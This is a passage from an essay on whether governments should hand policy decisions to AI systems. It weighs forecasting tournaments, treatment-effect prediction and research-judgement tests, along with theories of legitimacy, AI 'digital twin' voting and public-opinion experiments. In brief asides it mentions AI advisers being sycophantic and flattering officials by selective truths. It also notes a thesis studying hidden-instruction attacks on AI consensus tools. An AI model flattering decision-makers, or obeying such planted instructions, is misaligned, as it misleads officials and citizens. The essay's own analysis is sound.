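The politicians knew which districts were more conservative than others, but they overestimated conservatism in almost every district. Because so many of them erred in the same direction, their mistakes did not cancel out when they met in a legislature. Shared error is therefore a human problem too. Broockman and Skovron suspect that politicians were generalising from the people they heard from, since Republican citizens were more likely to contact them in those years. According to an interview in the Niskanen Center's *Elites Misperceive the Public*, unelected policy professionals tend to make the related mistake of assuming that the public shares their own opinions.

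A poll is a simple remedy when a politician misjudges public opinion. Broockman and Skovron cite experiments in which a single poll of constituents changed how legislators voted. Polling is a much smaller change than handing the decision to a machine.

Elected politicians are also susceptible to framing. In the classic test, people choose between a programme that will certainly save 200 of 600 lives and a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. More people take the gamble when the question gives the number who will die instead of the number who will live. *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2018) reports decision experiments with sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. Framing strongly affected the politicians' choices about risk. The politicians were also more attached to the status quo than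 other people, and more inclined to continue with something because they had already spent money on it.

These experiments rule out one defence of the status quo, that experienced politicians have learned not to be swayed by how an issue is presented. They did not, however, compare politicians with language models.

### Policy made overnight in Downing Street

In *How AI can transform policymaking*, Gilbert (2026) argues that governments should use AI tools, and begins with how badly they often make policy without them. Gilbert used to run data science in Downing Street, and more than once watched "four blokes from the same school" produce a policy overnight, over pizza and a beer or two, for announcement the next morning. Gilbert writes that when policies fail, it is almost always because nobody asked the questions that would have exposed their flaws, especially questions for the people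 who would have to carry out the policies.

Gilbert's main example is a £3.7 billion reform of probation in England and Wales. In 2014 the Ministry of Justice handed low-risk and medium-risk offenders to 21 private companies and paid them partly by results, without running a pilot. Reoffending figures take two years to arrive, and nobody could attribute them to a particular company, so the ministry was paying for results it could not measure. The ministry had forecast £10.4 billion in economic benefits. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but the number of offences per reoffender rose by 22%. Ending the contracts early cost another £467 million.

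Officials can use a language model to generate awkward questions about a plan at any hour and for very little money, and those questions might well have included how the ministry would measure the companies' results. This is a strong case for AI advice but a weaker one for giving AI authority, because the ministry did receive warnings. Probation staff objected to the reform, and in 2016 a parliamentary committee warned that the payment model could not work. Ministers might also have ignored criticism from an AI adviser, or the adviser might have been sycophantic and endorsed the reform.

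Poor measurement hides mistakes no matter who makes the decision, so the system would have faced the same lack of feedback as the ministry if it had been given the power to stop the reform. If it had blocked the reform, nobody would have seen what the reform would have done, and if it had approved a different one, the figures would still have taken two years to arrive.

### Forecasting tournaments between people and AI systems

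Human experts forecast poorly and simple statistical models often do better, so one would expect AI to overtake people at forecasting first. The most recent results suggest that the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots. The professionals earned their places with strong records on the platform. The method, as *FutureEval Spring Results* explains, is to compare the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

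*bots' score = 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)*

A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score for each tournament. The last column shows what each score would mean on a question where the professionals gave the correct outcome a probability of 80%.

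| Tournament | Bots' average score | Bots' equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 71% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 73% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 67% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 65% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 79% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 79.8% |

The professionals' lead in the summer was far too small to distinguish from chance. The bots fell further behind until mid-2025 and then almost closed the gap within a year. Individual professionals still have some advantage, as four of the ten beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

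Another comparison, ForecastBench, gave a similar result in July. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A system from Cassi AI was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and similar platforms. However, the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on later questions. It acknowledges that this estimate grows less reliable with time.

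Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas in practice superforecasters discuss questions and revise their answers. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the matter. It also suspects that AI systems partly copy market prices, because an earlier model's forecasts correlated almost perfectly (0.994) with the prices it was given. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of ForecastBench's 527 forecasters had reliably beaten the market price they received, after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest, so the objection about copying prices applies to the people as well.

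Copying existing forecasts is a bigger problem in government than in a tournament. A minister can look up the market's estimate of next month's interest rate without an AI system, and no market exists for the effect of a road charge on hospital cleaners. The Metaculus result is better evidence of independent judgement, because the organisers hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. It is also more convincing than several earlier claims that AI had matched superforecasters, which relied on questions whose outcomes were already known. *AI Forecasting in 2026* explains that information about the outcomes can easily leak into such tests.

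No minister seems to have entered these tournaments. But the professionals are among the best forecasters anywhere and had three days for each question, so it would be surprising if a busy minister matched them. The reply is therefore probably right that the best AI systems make fewer errors than politicians about events within a few months. Those systems are specialised: they search for news and combine many forecasts. A mayor who types a question into a chatbot is using something closer to a bot built from a single model and a simple prompt, and the best of those came 18th of 173 in the spring tournament.

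The time limit also matters. A typical question was how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of the year, whereas a pension reform takes decades to show its results.

### Predicting what a policy will do

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, tests a skill closer to policy advice, predicting how much difference an intervention will make. Economists often publish a detailed plan before they run an experiment. Vivalt gave these plans to language models that could not search the web and asked them to predict results that came out only after the models' knowledge cutoffs.

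The newest model in the test, GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions about 21 papers with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations. On a school test with a standard deviation of 15 points, that would be about 0.8 points. Predicting the average effect found in the other papers gave a median error of 0.082, or about 1.2 points. The model's mean squared error, which penalises large misses more heavily, was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for the simple average.

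The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. Vivalt asked each model for a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the range contained the result between 75% and 83% of the time. A minister who knows a forecast is uncertain can run a pilot first, which the Ministry of Justice did not do before its probation reform.

The models may have succeeded partly because they predicted small effects. Predicting that every intervention would do nothing gave a mean squared error of 0.040, not much worse than using the average. Even so, realistic expectations would be useful to a ministry that forecasts £10.4 billion in benefits from an untested reform.

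Vivalt did not put the same questions to human forecasters, so the test does not show that the models beat experts. Vivalt notes that experiments with detailed plans may be the easiest to predict. Many of these experiments also have little to do with national policy. For example, one question was how a pricing scheme would change the chance that a shop visitor bought something. But the sample also included studies of school phone bans and of limits on buying sugary drinks with food benefits, which are ordinary government decisions.

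A government should use good experimental evidence when it has it. Vivalt points out that when there is none, an AI forecast only needs to be better than the human guess it replaces. This applies the expected-loss test to advice, and AI may already pass that test for many small, well-described programmes.

### From the Riemann hypothesis to public policy

AI has improved even faster at mathematics. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. This conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers had been open since 1859. *The Wire* adds that the proof extends to a more general version, and that a separate proof of that version, found without AI, appeared the same day. A supporter may argue that if AI can help to solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics, it should be able to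 handle a transport budget.

One answer is that mathematicians can check a proof. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions that this one is in Lean. Lean is a programming language in which a computer verifies every step, so nobody has to trust the model that helped to write the proof. A model can also fail a thousand times without much harm if a checker recognises the one attempt that works. Developers can train models with the same kind of check by rewarding answers that pass. A government, however, cannot try a thousand pension formulas on its citizens and keep the best.

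Forecasting falls between mathematics and policy, because the answer arrives, but only later. AI systems have improved at mathematics and forecasting together, which suggests that some of the skill carries over. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, describes having doubted that language models could produce new insights of their own, and dropping the objection once they began solving important open problems in mathematics. In Vivalt's test, too, models with higher general ability tended to predict better, although the differences among the newer ones were small.

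Much policy work consists of deciding what the problem is, and skill at solving well-defined problems may help less with that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as having very high intelligence and very low wisdom, because it solves extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but the weakness would be serious in a government adviser. If a mayor asked for the cheapest way to cut traffic by a tenth, a system that took the request literally could recommend a charge that cut traffic only because the poorest drivers could no longer afford to drive.

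### Judging between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests judgement where no answer key exists, though in research and not politics. It measures whether AI models prefer the same proposals for AI safety research as experienced researchers do. The researchers scored proposals written by a model, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the two scores differed by at least two points out of five.

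The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preference in 60% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would agree 77% of the time. With so few pairs, each model's margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so even the best score is not far from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

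The gap may be smaller than it looks. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, which implies that it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how closely each one addressed it. This fault is specific, so it might be easy to correct.

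A supporter of AI could also object that disagreeing with experts is not an error, since the experts might be wrong and an original system would sometimes have good reasons to disagree. *IdeaTaste* (2026) offers some evidence against this explanation. It tests whether AI systems anticipate the problems and methods that researchers go on to choose. Because a proposal nobody chose may still be valuable, experts also assessed such proposals without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written them. They judged the AI proposals less feasible and less likely to succeed than human papers that also differed from the rest of the field's choices. Those ratings are still opinions, but they make it less likely that the AI systems simply have different tastes.

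Choosing between research proposals is like choosing between policies in that the results come years later and nobody sees what the rejected option would have achieved. Politics is probably harder to test, because Baig and colleagues could discard the pairs on which researchers were unsure, while a government has to decide questions on which informed people disagree, often about values. A low score on research proposals is therefore a reason to doubt AI's judgment on policy, but it does not measure how well AI would do there.

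### A duty to use the better method

Officials make decisions that affect millions of people, and plausibly owe them more than good intentions. On one view, they also owe the public the best available methods. If a reliably better way of deciding exists at a reasonable cost, an official who ignores it out of habit or distaste for machines lets people suffer avoidable harm. The philosopher Jason Brennan defends the related principle that imposing decisions on people through an incompetent process is presumptively unjust.

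This is a good argument. A finance minister needs a better reason to ignore forecasts as accurate as a professional's than that a machine made them. But the duty applies only where someone has shown that the method is better. That evidence now exists for short-term forecasts, but not for choosing policies. The duty also covers human methods, such as forecasting teams, pilot schemes and opinion polls, which a government should try before it assumes that only AI can prevent bad decisions. And a minister can meet the duty by reading a good forecast and taking it seriously. Better forecasts create a duty to hand over the decision only if ministers who have them still do worse than the system would alone.

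Some of the public would go further than consultation. In a 2019 survey, the Center for the Governance of Change at IE University in Spain found that a quarter of Europeans favoured letting AI make important decisions about running their country. In 2021, the Center asked people in 11 countries about reducing the number of national members of parliament and giving those seats to an algorithm. Among European respondents, 51% supported the idea. Support was 66% in Spain, while 69% of respondents in Britain opposed it.

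Both surveys took place before ChatGPT existed, so respondents were imagining a system that few had experience of. Someone who would replace politicians with an unspecified algorithm may mainly be expressing a low opinion of politicians. That opinion is relevant to the reply because it shows how little some people think they would lose by replacing them, but it is not evidence that an AI system would govern better. Whether popular support could give an AI system the right to govern does not depend on accuracy.

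### What changes as error rates fall

The premise that AI systems err often enough to matter weakens most directly. It is already weak for short-term forecasts and will probably become so for factual briefings. The objection that one system's errors affect everybody is also weaker, because a system that errs 1% of the time can make errors up to ten times as harmful as those of the minister in the earlier example without doing more harm overall.

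But each error may cost more as errors become rarer, because officials stop looking for them and the ones that remain can do damage for longer. Suppose the AI system in that example improves from a 5% error rate to 1%, while the average cost of an error rises from £3 million to £9 million because nobody catches it early. Over 1,000 decisions, the system's loss falls from £150 million to £90 million. It now does better than the minister, who loses £100 million, but its loss has fallen by only 40% even though it makes 80% fewer errors.

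Greater accuracy affects the premise about human checking differently, by strengthening the argument for removing the reviewer. Defenders of delegation would still need separate evidence for each kind of question, since a model can forecast well but judge research proposals poorly, as Claude Fable 5 did.

Accuracy does less to weaken the premise about flattery. A politician has more reason to trust the factual claims of a system that never says anything false, but such a system can still flatter by choosing which truths to mention.

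Inconsistency also differs between forecasts and value questions. When Vivalt repeated identical requests, the newer models' forecasts barely changed, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 between the two runs. Unlike forecasts, which can converge on what will happen, answers to a pure value question have nothing comparable to converge on. A lower error rate doesn't help a mayor judge whether the time a road charge saves is worth its cost to low-paid workers.

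## Whether an accurate system would have the right to decide

Suppose an AI system forecast the effects of every policy correctly, left out nothing important, gave the same advice however officials worded the question, and never flattered anyone. It still could not look up the answer to a pure value question, because such questions have no error rate, but it would be right about everything else. The case against delegation would be much weaker, because its premises are mainly about faults that this system would not have.

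Any remaining objection has to be about legitimacy, the right to decide for others, which is different from being likely to decide well. In private life, people often have one without the other. A neighbour who is a gifted investor might manage a family's savings much better than the family does, but has no right to move their money without asking. Philosophers disagree about whether the same is true of governing.

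### Judging governments by results or by procedure

The legal scholar John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, sorts theories of legitimacy into three groups. Instrumentalists judge a way of making decisions by its results, such as less crime or greater well-being. Proceduralists judge it by features that don't depend on the results, such as whether the people affected can understand the process and contribute to it. Mixed theories count both. Danaher prefers a mixed theory because he thinks the pure versions lead to odd conclusions. Pure instrumentalism could justify a court treating witnesses cruelly whenever this made its verdicts more accurate, and pure proceduralism could justify a decision that was clearly going to do harm, as long as the process was respectful and open.

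An instrumentalist can reply that the witnesses' suffering is itself a bad result, and that people's resentment at being governed by a machine is one too. But that resentment disappears if people get used to the arrangement, whereas a proceduralist thinks something could still be wrong when everyone is content.

### Why knowing best does not make someone the boss

The idea that the wise should rule is ancient, and so is its usual illustration. Nobody takes a vote on how to treat a sick patient, because a doctor knows better than a crowd. The philosopher David Estlund, in *Making truth safe for democracy*, breaks the argument for rule by those who know best into three claims:

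1. Claims about what a government ought to do are often true or false.
2. A relatively small number of people know these truths significantly better than everyone else.
3. Their knowledge is a strong moral reason for them to hold political power.

Estlund thinks defenders of democracy are mistaken to attack either of the first two claims, as many do. Someone who denies that any political claim is true can't consistently say that a law passed by a majority is unjust. It is also hard to deny that some people judge politics better than others, since nearly everyone thinks some judge it very badly.

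Estlund instead rejects the third claim, the step from expertise to power, which he calls the expert/boss fallacy. In a debate published by Cato Unbound (2006), he asked, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" The medical analogy does not support this step, as he explains in *Democratic Authority* (2007), because a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis.

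He proposes that nobody may rule others without a justification that all qualified points of view could accept. The view that one's own race should rule the others does not qualify, so a person who holds it cannot block a justification by rejecting it. But many mistaken views do qualify. Even if the pope had direct access to God's will, it would not follow that a state may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine, because an atheist can reasonably doubt the pope's expertise.

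In his Cato Unbound debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, Estlund argued that replacing "Catholics" with "economists" does not improve the argument. Educated people have often shared other traits, such as class, race or religion, that distorted their moral judgement. Researchers can now allow for the traits they know about, but a citizen could reasonably suspect that there are others. A reasonable suspicion, even a mistaken one, is enough to stop the experts' knowledge from giving them authority over the citizens who hold that suspicion. Estlund conjectures that no division of citizens into those who know and those who don't could avoid such suspicion.

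The same test might seem to rule out democracy, since some people reasonably doubt that majorities decide well. Estlund answers that ranking people needs more justification than majority rule does, because it places some people permanently under others, whereas a person who loses one majority vote may win the next.

He also thinks accuracy matters. If only fairness mattered, a government could settle every question by tossing a coin, which would be perfectly fair and much cheaper than an election. Hardly anyone would accept this, so people must expect a vote to do better than chance. He compares democracy to a jury trial, whose verdict binds the jailer even when it is wrong, partly because trials tend to get things right. He argues that democratic laws bind people in a similar way because democracy is the most accurate procedure that passes the acceptability test. He concedes that "there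 might even be more accurate procedures" that fail it.

### An AI system as the expert

Estlund wrote about human experts, but an accurate AI system might do better on his test than they do. His 1990s essay summed up the difficulty as "Who will know the knowers?" For forecasts, citizens could answer this by checking the system's record. If it had published its predictions for ten years and was nearly always right, they could hardly have reasonable grounds to deny that it forecasts well.

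The record would not show how well the system weighs one group's interests against another's. It also would not rule out a slant that came with the accuracy, just as Estlund allows that other traits might come with education. A citizen who knows that tests have found political leanings in language models, or that a company chose the training data, has reasonable grounds to suspect one. On this test, the system could earn general acceptance as a forecaster but not as a ruler. A parliament that used the system's forecasts might have a stronger claim to be obeyed than one that did not, because its procedure would be more accurate and no less acceptable.

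One weakness of the test is that so much depends on the word "qualified". A resident might still reject the system's forecasts of bus ridership after a decade of correct ones. If that view qualifies, stubborn doubters can block almost anything. If it doesn't, the test gradually becomes a demand that people accept good evidence, which would favor an accurate system.

Another difficulty comes from a different part of Estlund's theory, where he argues that when it would be wrong to refuse someone's authority, the refusal has no effect, and the person who refused is bound as if they had agreed. In his example, a flight attendant directs passengers to help the injured after a crash, and a passenger who refuses is still obliged to help. *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority* objects that this reasoning would bind people to whichever procedure best solves the moral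 problem, and that this might be an expert procedure instead of a democratic one.

After a crash, a competent flight attendant can have the authority to direct passengers without being elected, and an accurate AI system might have the authority to govern for the same reason. This seems a more serious problem for using Estlund against AI rule than the vagueness of "qualified". The best reply is probably that a crash is brief and everyone there has the same urgent goal, while a government's work never ends and much of it consists of choosing between goals.

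### Decisions that people cannot follow

Danaher's concern, by contrast, does not depend on anyone claiming to be wiser. He uses the word "algocracy" for government in which algorithms structure and limit how people can take part in decisions, which can happen without any machine seizing power. He argues that legitimate procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by reducing both participation and understanding.

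Danaher illustrates the process with Amazon's warehouses. People used to store similar goods together, so anyone could work out where to find a book. Amazon's algorithm puts each item wherever there is space, which is more efficient, but workers cannot find anything without its directions. They know what the system is for but cannot follow what it does. Danaher expects public decisions to change in the same way, through small steps that are each attractive because the results are good.

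It would not be enough, in his view, for citizens to know the general purpose of a system, such as finding likely tax evaders. They need to be able to examine the factors it relies on, though not every detail. He sees three obstacles to this:

- Companies and agencies keep their systems secret, either to protect their business or to stop people from gaming the system.
- Systems that learn from data form their own rules, which even their programmers may be unable to explain.
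- Programmers build systems on top of other systems, so that nobody understands the whole.

Danaher wrote this before chatbots were widely used. A language model can now explain its advice in plain words as often as people ask. That helps people take part, but the model also generates the explanation, which may not describe what produced the advice. Agencies that let a model write the reasons for their rules face the same problem.

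Human government is hard to follow too. Few citizens could explain their country's tax code, and officials do not always know or admit why they decided something. But citizens have opposition politicians, journalists, judges and others who each understand part of it and can question whoever was responsible. Danaher's requirement is more plausible if it means that these people must be able to do this work. An AI system could in principle meet it if its owners gave them enough access.

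Danaher does not want to dismantle such systems. Algorithms can find patterns of tax evasion that an understaffed agency would miss, and the recovered tax pays for public services. He also takes seriously an argument by Tal Zarsky, another legal scholar, that automation can make procedures fairer. A police officer who chooses whom to search may be biased against a minority without knowing it, and Zarsky suspects that some unease about automation comes from a majority that benefits from this bias. Danaher does not fully endorse the argument, because programmers can build their own biases into a system. But the argument shows that a proceduralist cannot assume the human procedure is better.

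### The right to a competent decision

The opposing view starts from the people who suffer when a government decides badly. Jason Brennan holds that imposing decisions through an incompetent process is presumptively unjust. He compares citizens to defendants, who would have a grievance against a jury that ignored the evidence even if its verdict happened to be right. Brennan thinks citizens have the same grievance against an ignorant electorate. According to Caplan's summary in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, he concludes that uninformed and irrational voters should not be allowed to vote, and that rule by the well-informed would at least be less unjust than universal suffrage.

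Brennan denies that he commits the expert/boss fallacy, which is to think that expertise is a sufficient reason for holding power. His argument starts from incompetence rather than expertise, and he regards incompetence as a reason for people not to hold power over others.

If four advisers make a policy overnight while a reliable AI system sits unused, the people harmed by the policy have a real complaint, even if they don't believe that knowledge gives anyone the right to rule. This complaint gives an accurate system a better case than the claim that it knows best. The standard for competent decisions can also be low enough that hardly anyone would dispute it, just as people don't need a theory of justice to see that a jury shouldn't ignore the evidence.

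But taking power from the incompetent does not determine who should have it instead. The remedy for a bad jury is a new trial with another jury, not a verdict from whoever predicts guilt most accurately. Likewise, an incompetent minister might be replaced by another minister or given better advice. Brennan's principle would favour giving the decision to the AI system only if every acceptable human arrangement remained incompetent even with the system's help. That becomes less likely as the system's advice becomes more accurate and easier to get, unless ministers ignore it.

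### A better budget that nobody can vote out

Suppose a city agrees on two measures of a good budget, how long people wait for home care and how many buses run on time. An AI system sets the budget and does better than the council on both measures for the same money, but nobody can question or remove it.

| Budget | Wait for home care | Buses on time |
|---|---|---|
| The council's | 10 weeks | 80% |
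| Budget A, which the AI system adopts | 9 weeks | 92% |
| Budget B, which it could have adopted | 6 weeks | 82% |

An instrumentalist will say that the city should keep the system, because care comes sooner, the buses are more punctual, and a resident who waits an extra week so that councillors can keep deciding may not feel more respected. This is a good reply to anyone who would restore the council's budget on principle. The council's budget has a higher expected loss, and nothing on the agreed list makes up for it.

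In the table, budget B also beats the council's budget on both agreed measures, and people who need care would wait three weeks less under B than under A. These results are a strong reason to reject the council's budget, but they don't justify choosing A over B. The system made no error by choosing A, since the city never agreed how many punctual buses are worth a week of waiting. But it did make a political choice between bus passengers and people who need care, and those who lost have nobody to take it up with.

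The city could show the council both budgets and let it vote. This would take time, and the council might still choose badly, but the city would keep nearly all of the improvement.

Even someone who cares only about results has reason to want a way to remove the system, because the agreed measures go out of date. After ten years the residents may worry most about flooding, which neither measure covers, while the system keeps improving the buses. An election is a clumsy way to tell a government that its goals are wrong, but without one the city may have no way to do so.

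The strongest argument for letting the system decide is that democracies already give important decisions to people whom voters cannot remove. In many countries a central bank sets interest rates, and its governor is not elected. Anyone who accepts this cannot object to the AI system merely because it is unelected. However, a legislature sets the central bank's goals and can change them, and the governor has to explain decisions to politicians and the press. If the city's system had a published mandate from the council, answered councillors' questions and follow-up questions, and lost its power whenever the council voted to take it back, much of the objection would disappear. The remaining objection would be to the scope of its power, because a central bank sets interest rates to serve one or two goals, while a budget involves choosing among nearly all of the city's goals.

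### Who answers for a wrong decision

Someone who answers for a decision has to explain it and face some consequence if it was a bad one. An AI system can produce an explanation, but switching it off is not much of a consequence, because it has no career or reputation to lose. A minister has both, and the risk of losing them is a reason to be careful beforehand. The company that built the system can pay compensation, but voters cannot dismiss the company, and it may never have considered the choice between the buses and home care.

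A minister or mayor who adopts an AI system's advice can presumably still take the blame for it, as ministers already do for decisions by officials they have never met. Explaining the decision is harder. The chief constable retired after the Birmingham football ban, so someone did face a consequence, but when Parliament had asked him where the false match came from, he did not know.

A minister who adopts AI advice can therefore answer for it, provided the minister knows where it came from, understands the reasons well enough to defend them under questioning, and had a real chance to reject it. "The system is nearly always right" is a good explanation for trusting a forecast of tax receipts, but it is an evasion when the minister is asked why they chose budget A over budget B, because the system has no record of being right about that choice.

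The number of decisions also affects whether anyone can answer for them. Albania's decree made Edi Rama responsible for the virtual minister Diella, so there is at least a named person to hold accountable. If Diella ever evaluates thousands of tenders, Rama could answer for the choice to use it, but hardly for each award. A firm that lost a contract needs a reason specific to its own bid.

The law is not well prepared for AI systems that make decisions. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) point out in *The Digital Gorilla* that the legal standards for delegation, reason-giving and judicial review still assume human officials, even though agencies increasingly use AI to generate, interpret and carry out policy. They see a similar gap in private law, where firms can deploy AI widely without a clear account of who is responsible when it makes the decisions in practice.

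Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose to treat some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, with checks and balances among all four. The proposal does not treat AI systems as persons, and it could help lawmakers notice where power has moved. But a government that can describe its AI system as an actor may find it easier to blame the system for a choice that officials made when they bought it or wrote its instructions.

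### AI representatives for individual citizens

One proposal, which its supporters call augmented democracy, tries to avoid rule by a single system. Each citizen would have an AI representative, or "digital twin", that learned the citizen's preferences and could vote on thousands of questions the citizen had no time to study. No expert would rule anyone, because each twin would represent only its own citizen.

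In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, a doctoral thesis from Toulouse, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) reports a test of whether models can predict such preferences. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies from the candidates' programmes, such as curbing tax evasion or privatising more state companies. The researchers trained language models on the choices of half the participants. The models then predicted the choices of the other half from facts such as age, sex, education, location and political leaning.

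The predictions were right about 70% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models usually did better than the simple rule that left-wing participants prefer Lula's policies and conservatives prefer Bolsonaro's. They could also predict many choices between two policies from the same candidate, which that rule can't do. The experiment first appeared in 2024 and used older models such as GPT-3.5, so current ones would probably score higher. A twin given a citizen's earlier choices should also do better than one given only the citizen's age and education.

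At 77% accuracy, the twins would still misreport almost one choice in four. If the mistakes were equally common on both sides, they would shrink a majority but usually not reverse it. But the models predicted liberal and college-educated participants more accurately than others, and unequal accuracy can change the result. Suppose that 55 of 100 voters favour a road charge and 45 oppose it, and that the twins are right about 70% of the supporters and 85% of the opponents, which averages 77%. The twins would cast about 45 votes in favour, including about 7 cast by mistake on behalf of opponents. The charge would lose by about 45 votes to 55, although a majority wanted it.

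Gudiño-Rosero is cautious about using such twins. Some models changed their predictions when the order of the two policies was reversed, and in some cases they were consistent less than 70% of the time. The thesis also examines attacks in which someone hides instructions in the text that an AI system reads while looking for a consensus, to shift the result. Citizens who trusted their twins might stop following politics, and a government that turned authoritarian could use the twins' data to monitor people. The thesis concludes that its results do not support handing political decisions to autonomous AI. It favours systems that citizens control, or twins of elected representatives, built from public records, that help people understand and debate their positions.

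Better models could remove the prediction errors, but even a perfect prediction of a vote would not be a vote. A surgeon who is certain that a patient would agree to an operation still has to ask if the patient is awake. Asking lets the patient change their mind and makes the decision theirs. People also change their opinions during a campaign because they hear arguments and defend their views to others. A twin trained on last year's opinions might miss these changes, and if it voted without asking the citizen, the citizen would have less reason to take part in the debate.

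A twin that suggested a vote and waited for the citizen's approval would avoid most of these objections. The citizen would then be in the same position as a minister with an AI adviser, and would face the same temptation to approve everything unread.

### How citizens judge decisions made with AI

Researchers have also asked whether people regard decisions by AI as legitimate. Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich ran an experiment in April 2019, more than three years before the release of ChatGPT. They had 572 people in Germany read about how the European Union divides its annual budget. Some read that politicians decide, some that an AI system decides, and some that politicians pass proposals made by an AI system. All saw the same spending chart and rated the process and the result on scales from 1 to 5. The table compares the ratings for the two arrangements involving AI with those for politicians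 alone.

| What people rated | AI system alone | AI proposes, politicians decide |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' chance to take part | 0.49 lower | 0.26 lower |
| Quality of the process | 0.35 lower | No significant difference |
| Achieving the budget's goals | 0.22 lower | No significant difference |
| Acceptance of the decision | 0.35 lower | No significant difference |

Participants accepted the same budget less readily when an AI system had set it. This fits the proceduralists' view that people care about more than results. But the participants also thought the AI system would be worse at achieving the budget's goals, so the experiment does not show how they would judge a system they believed to be accurate. The sample was not representative. Participants also did not think highly of the existing procedure, rating decisions made by politicians alone at only 1.9 out of 5 for citizens' chance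 to take part.

A later experiment supports part of this result. Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis?*, asked 1,205 German citizens about choosing sites for wind turbines. People thought citizens had slightly more say when politicians decided without AI, but their ratings of the process and its results did not detectably differ. Describing energy supply as a matter of national security did not make support from AI significantly more acceptable.

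The study did not include a system that decides alone, so it cannot count as a replication of the most striking finding from 2019. The journal received the paper in January 2024, so its participants had not seen what current systems can do. Lünich and colleagues also cite a 2023 survey in which only about 15% of Germans favoured using AI in political decisions.

Public support for giving AI a role in political decisions depends a good deal on what people are asked. Gudiño-Rosero mentions a 2024 study in which more than 60% of people would approve of giving AI a quarter of the weight in a decision and politicians the rest. Support in elections has been weaker. In Tama, a suburb of Tokyo, an "AI mayor" candidacy received 4,013 votes in 2018 and 516 in 2022.

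These figures don't settle whether an AI system would have the right to decide, because Estlund's test depends on whether people could reasonably object, and an objection can be reasonable even if few people share it. A vote would carry more weight than a survey because it can grant authority. If a city approved the AI budget system in a referendum and could repeal it in another, the system would have a claim to decide that accuracy alone could not give it. Without the option of repeal, that claim would weaken each year, as a growing share of residents would never have had the chance to vote on the system.

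## Rules for using AI advice in government

A government can ban AI advice, let a system set a whole budget, or choose among many rules in between about which tasks officials may hand over and what they must do first. Sill (2026), in *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes*, favours AI for practical, well-defined tasks, with testing and oversight wherever it influences decisions about people's rights, benefits or safety. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) advises American state officials to ask first whether they should use AI at all, because too many go straight to asking how.

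*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) gives a reason for caution that does not depend on errors. Public bodies carry out laws and look after the long-term stability of the state and society. The paper argues that both jobs require officials who are moral agents, meaning people who can recognise a duty and be responsible for meeting it. It also argues that AI may help with one job while interfering with the other. For example, software could apply a benefit cut exactly as the legislature wrote it, but a ministry that had replaced its caseworkers might be slow to learn that the cut was making people homeless.

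These positions all permit some AI advice, so a government still needs a way to decide what to delegate. Legislatures have long faced a similar question when giving power to expert agencies.

### What administrative law requires before delegation

Administrative law governs public agencies. Legislators create an agency because they lack the time or knowledge to decide, say, how much soot is safe to breathe, but they then have trouble telling whether the agency is doing what they created it to do. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, the legal scholar Caputo (2025) points out that people who delegate to AI have the same two problems, because they may have less information than the system and its decisions may serve goals other than theirs. The paper is about governing AI, but the tests it borrows from American administrative law apply to public policy generally.

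When Congress delegates power to an agency, it must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. An instruction to "improve housing" would fail a strict version of this test, because it doesn't settle whose housing matters most or what the government may sacrifice for it. American courts have not applied the test strictly, and the Supreme Court recently declined to revive tighter limits on delegation. A government that borrowed the test for AI would need a stricter version, because a committee can question agency staff about how they filled the gaps in a vague law, but people may not notice how a model filled the gaps in a vague prompt.

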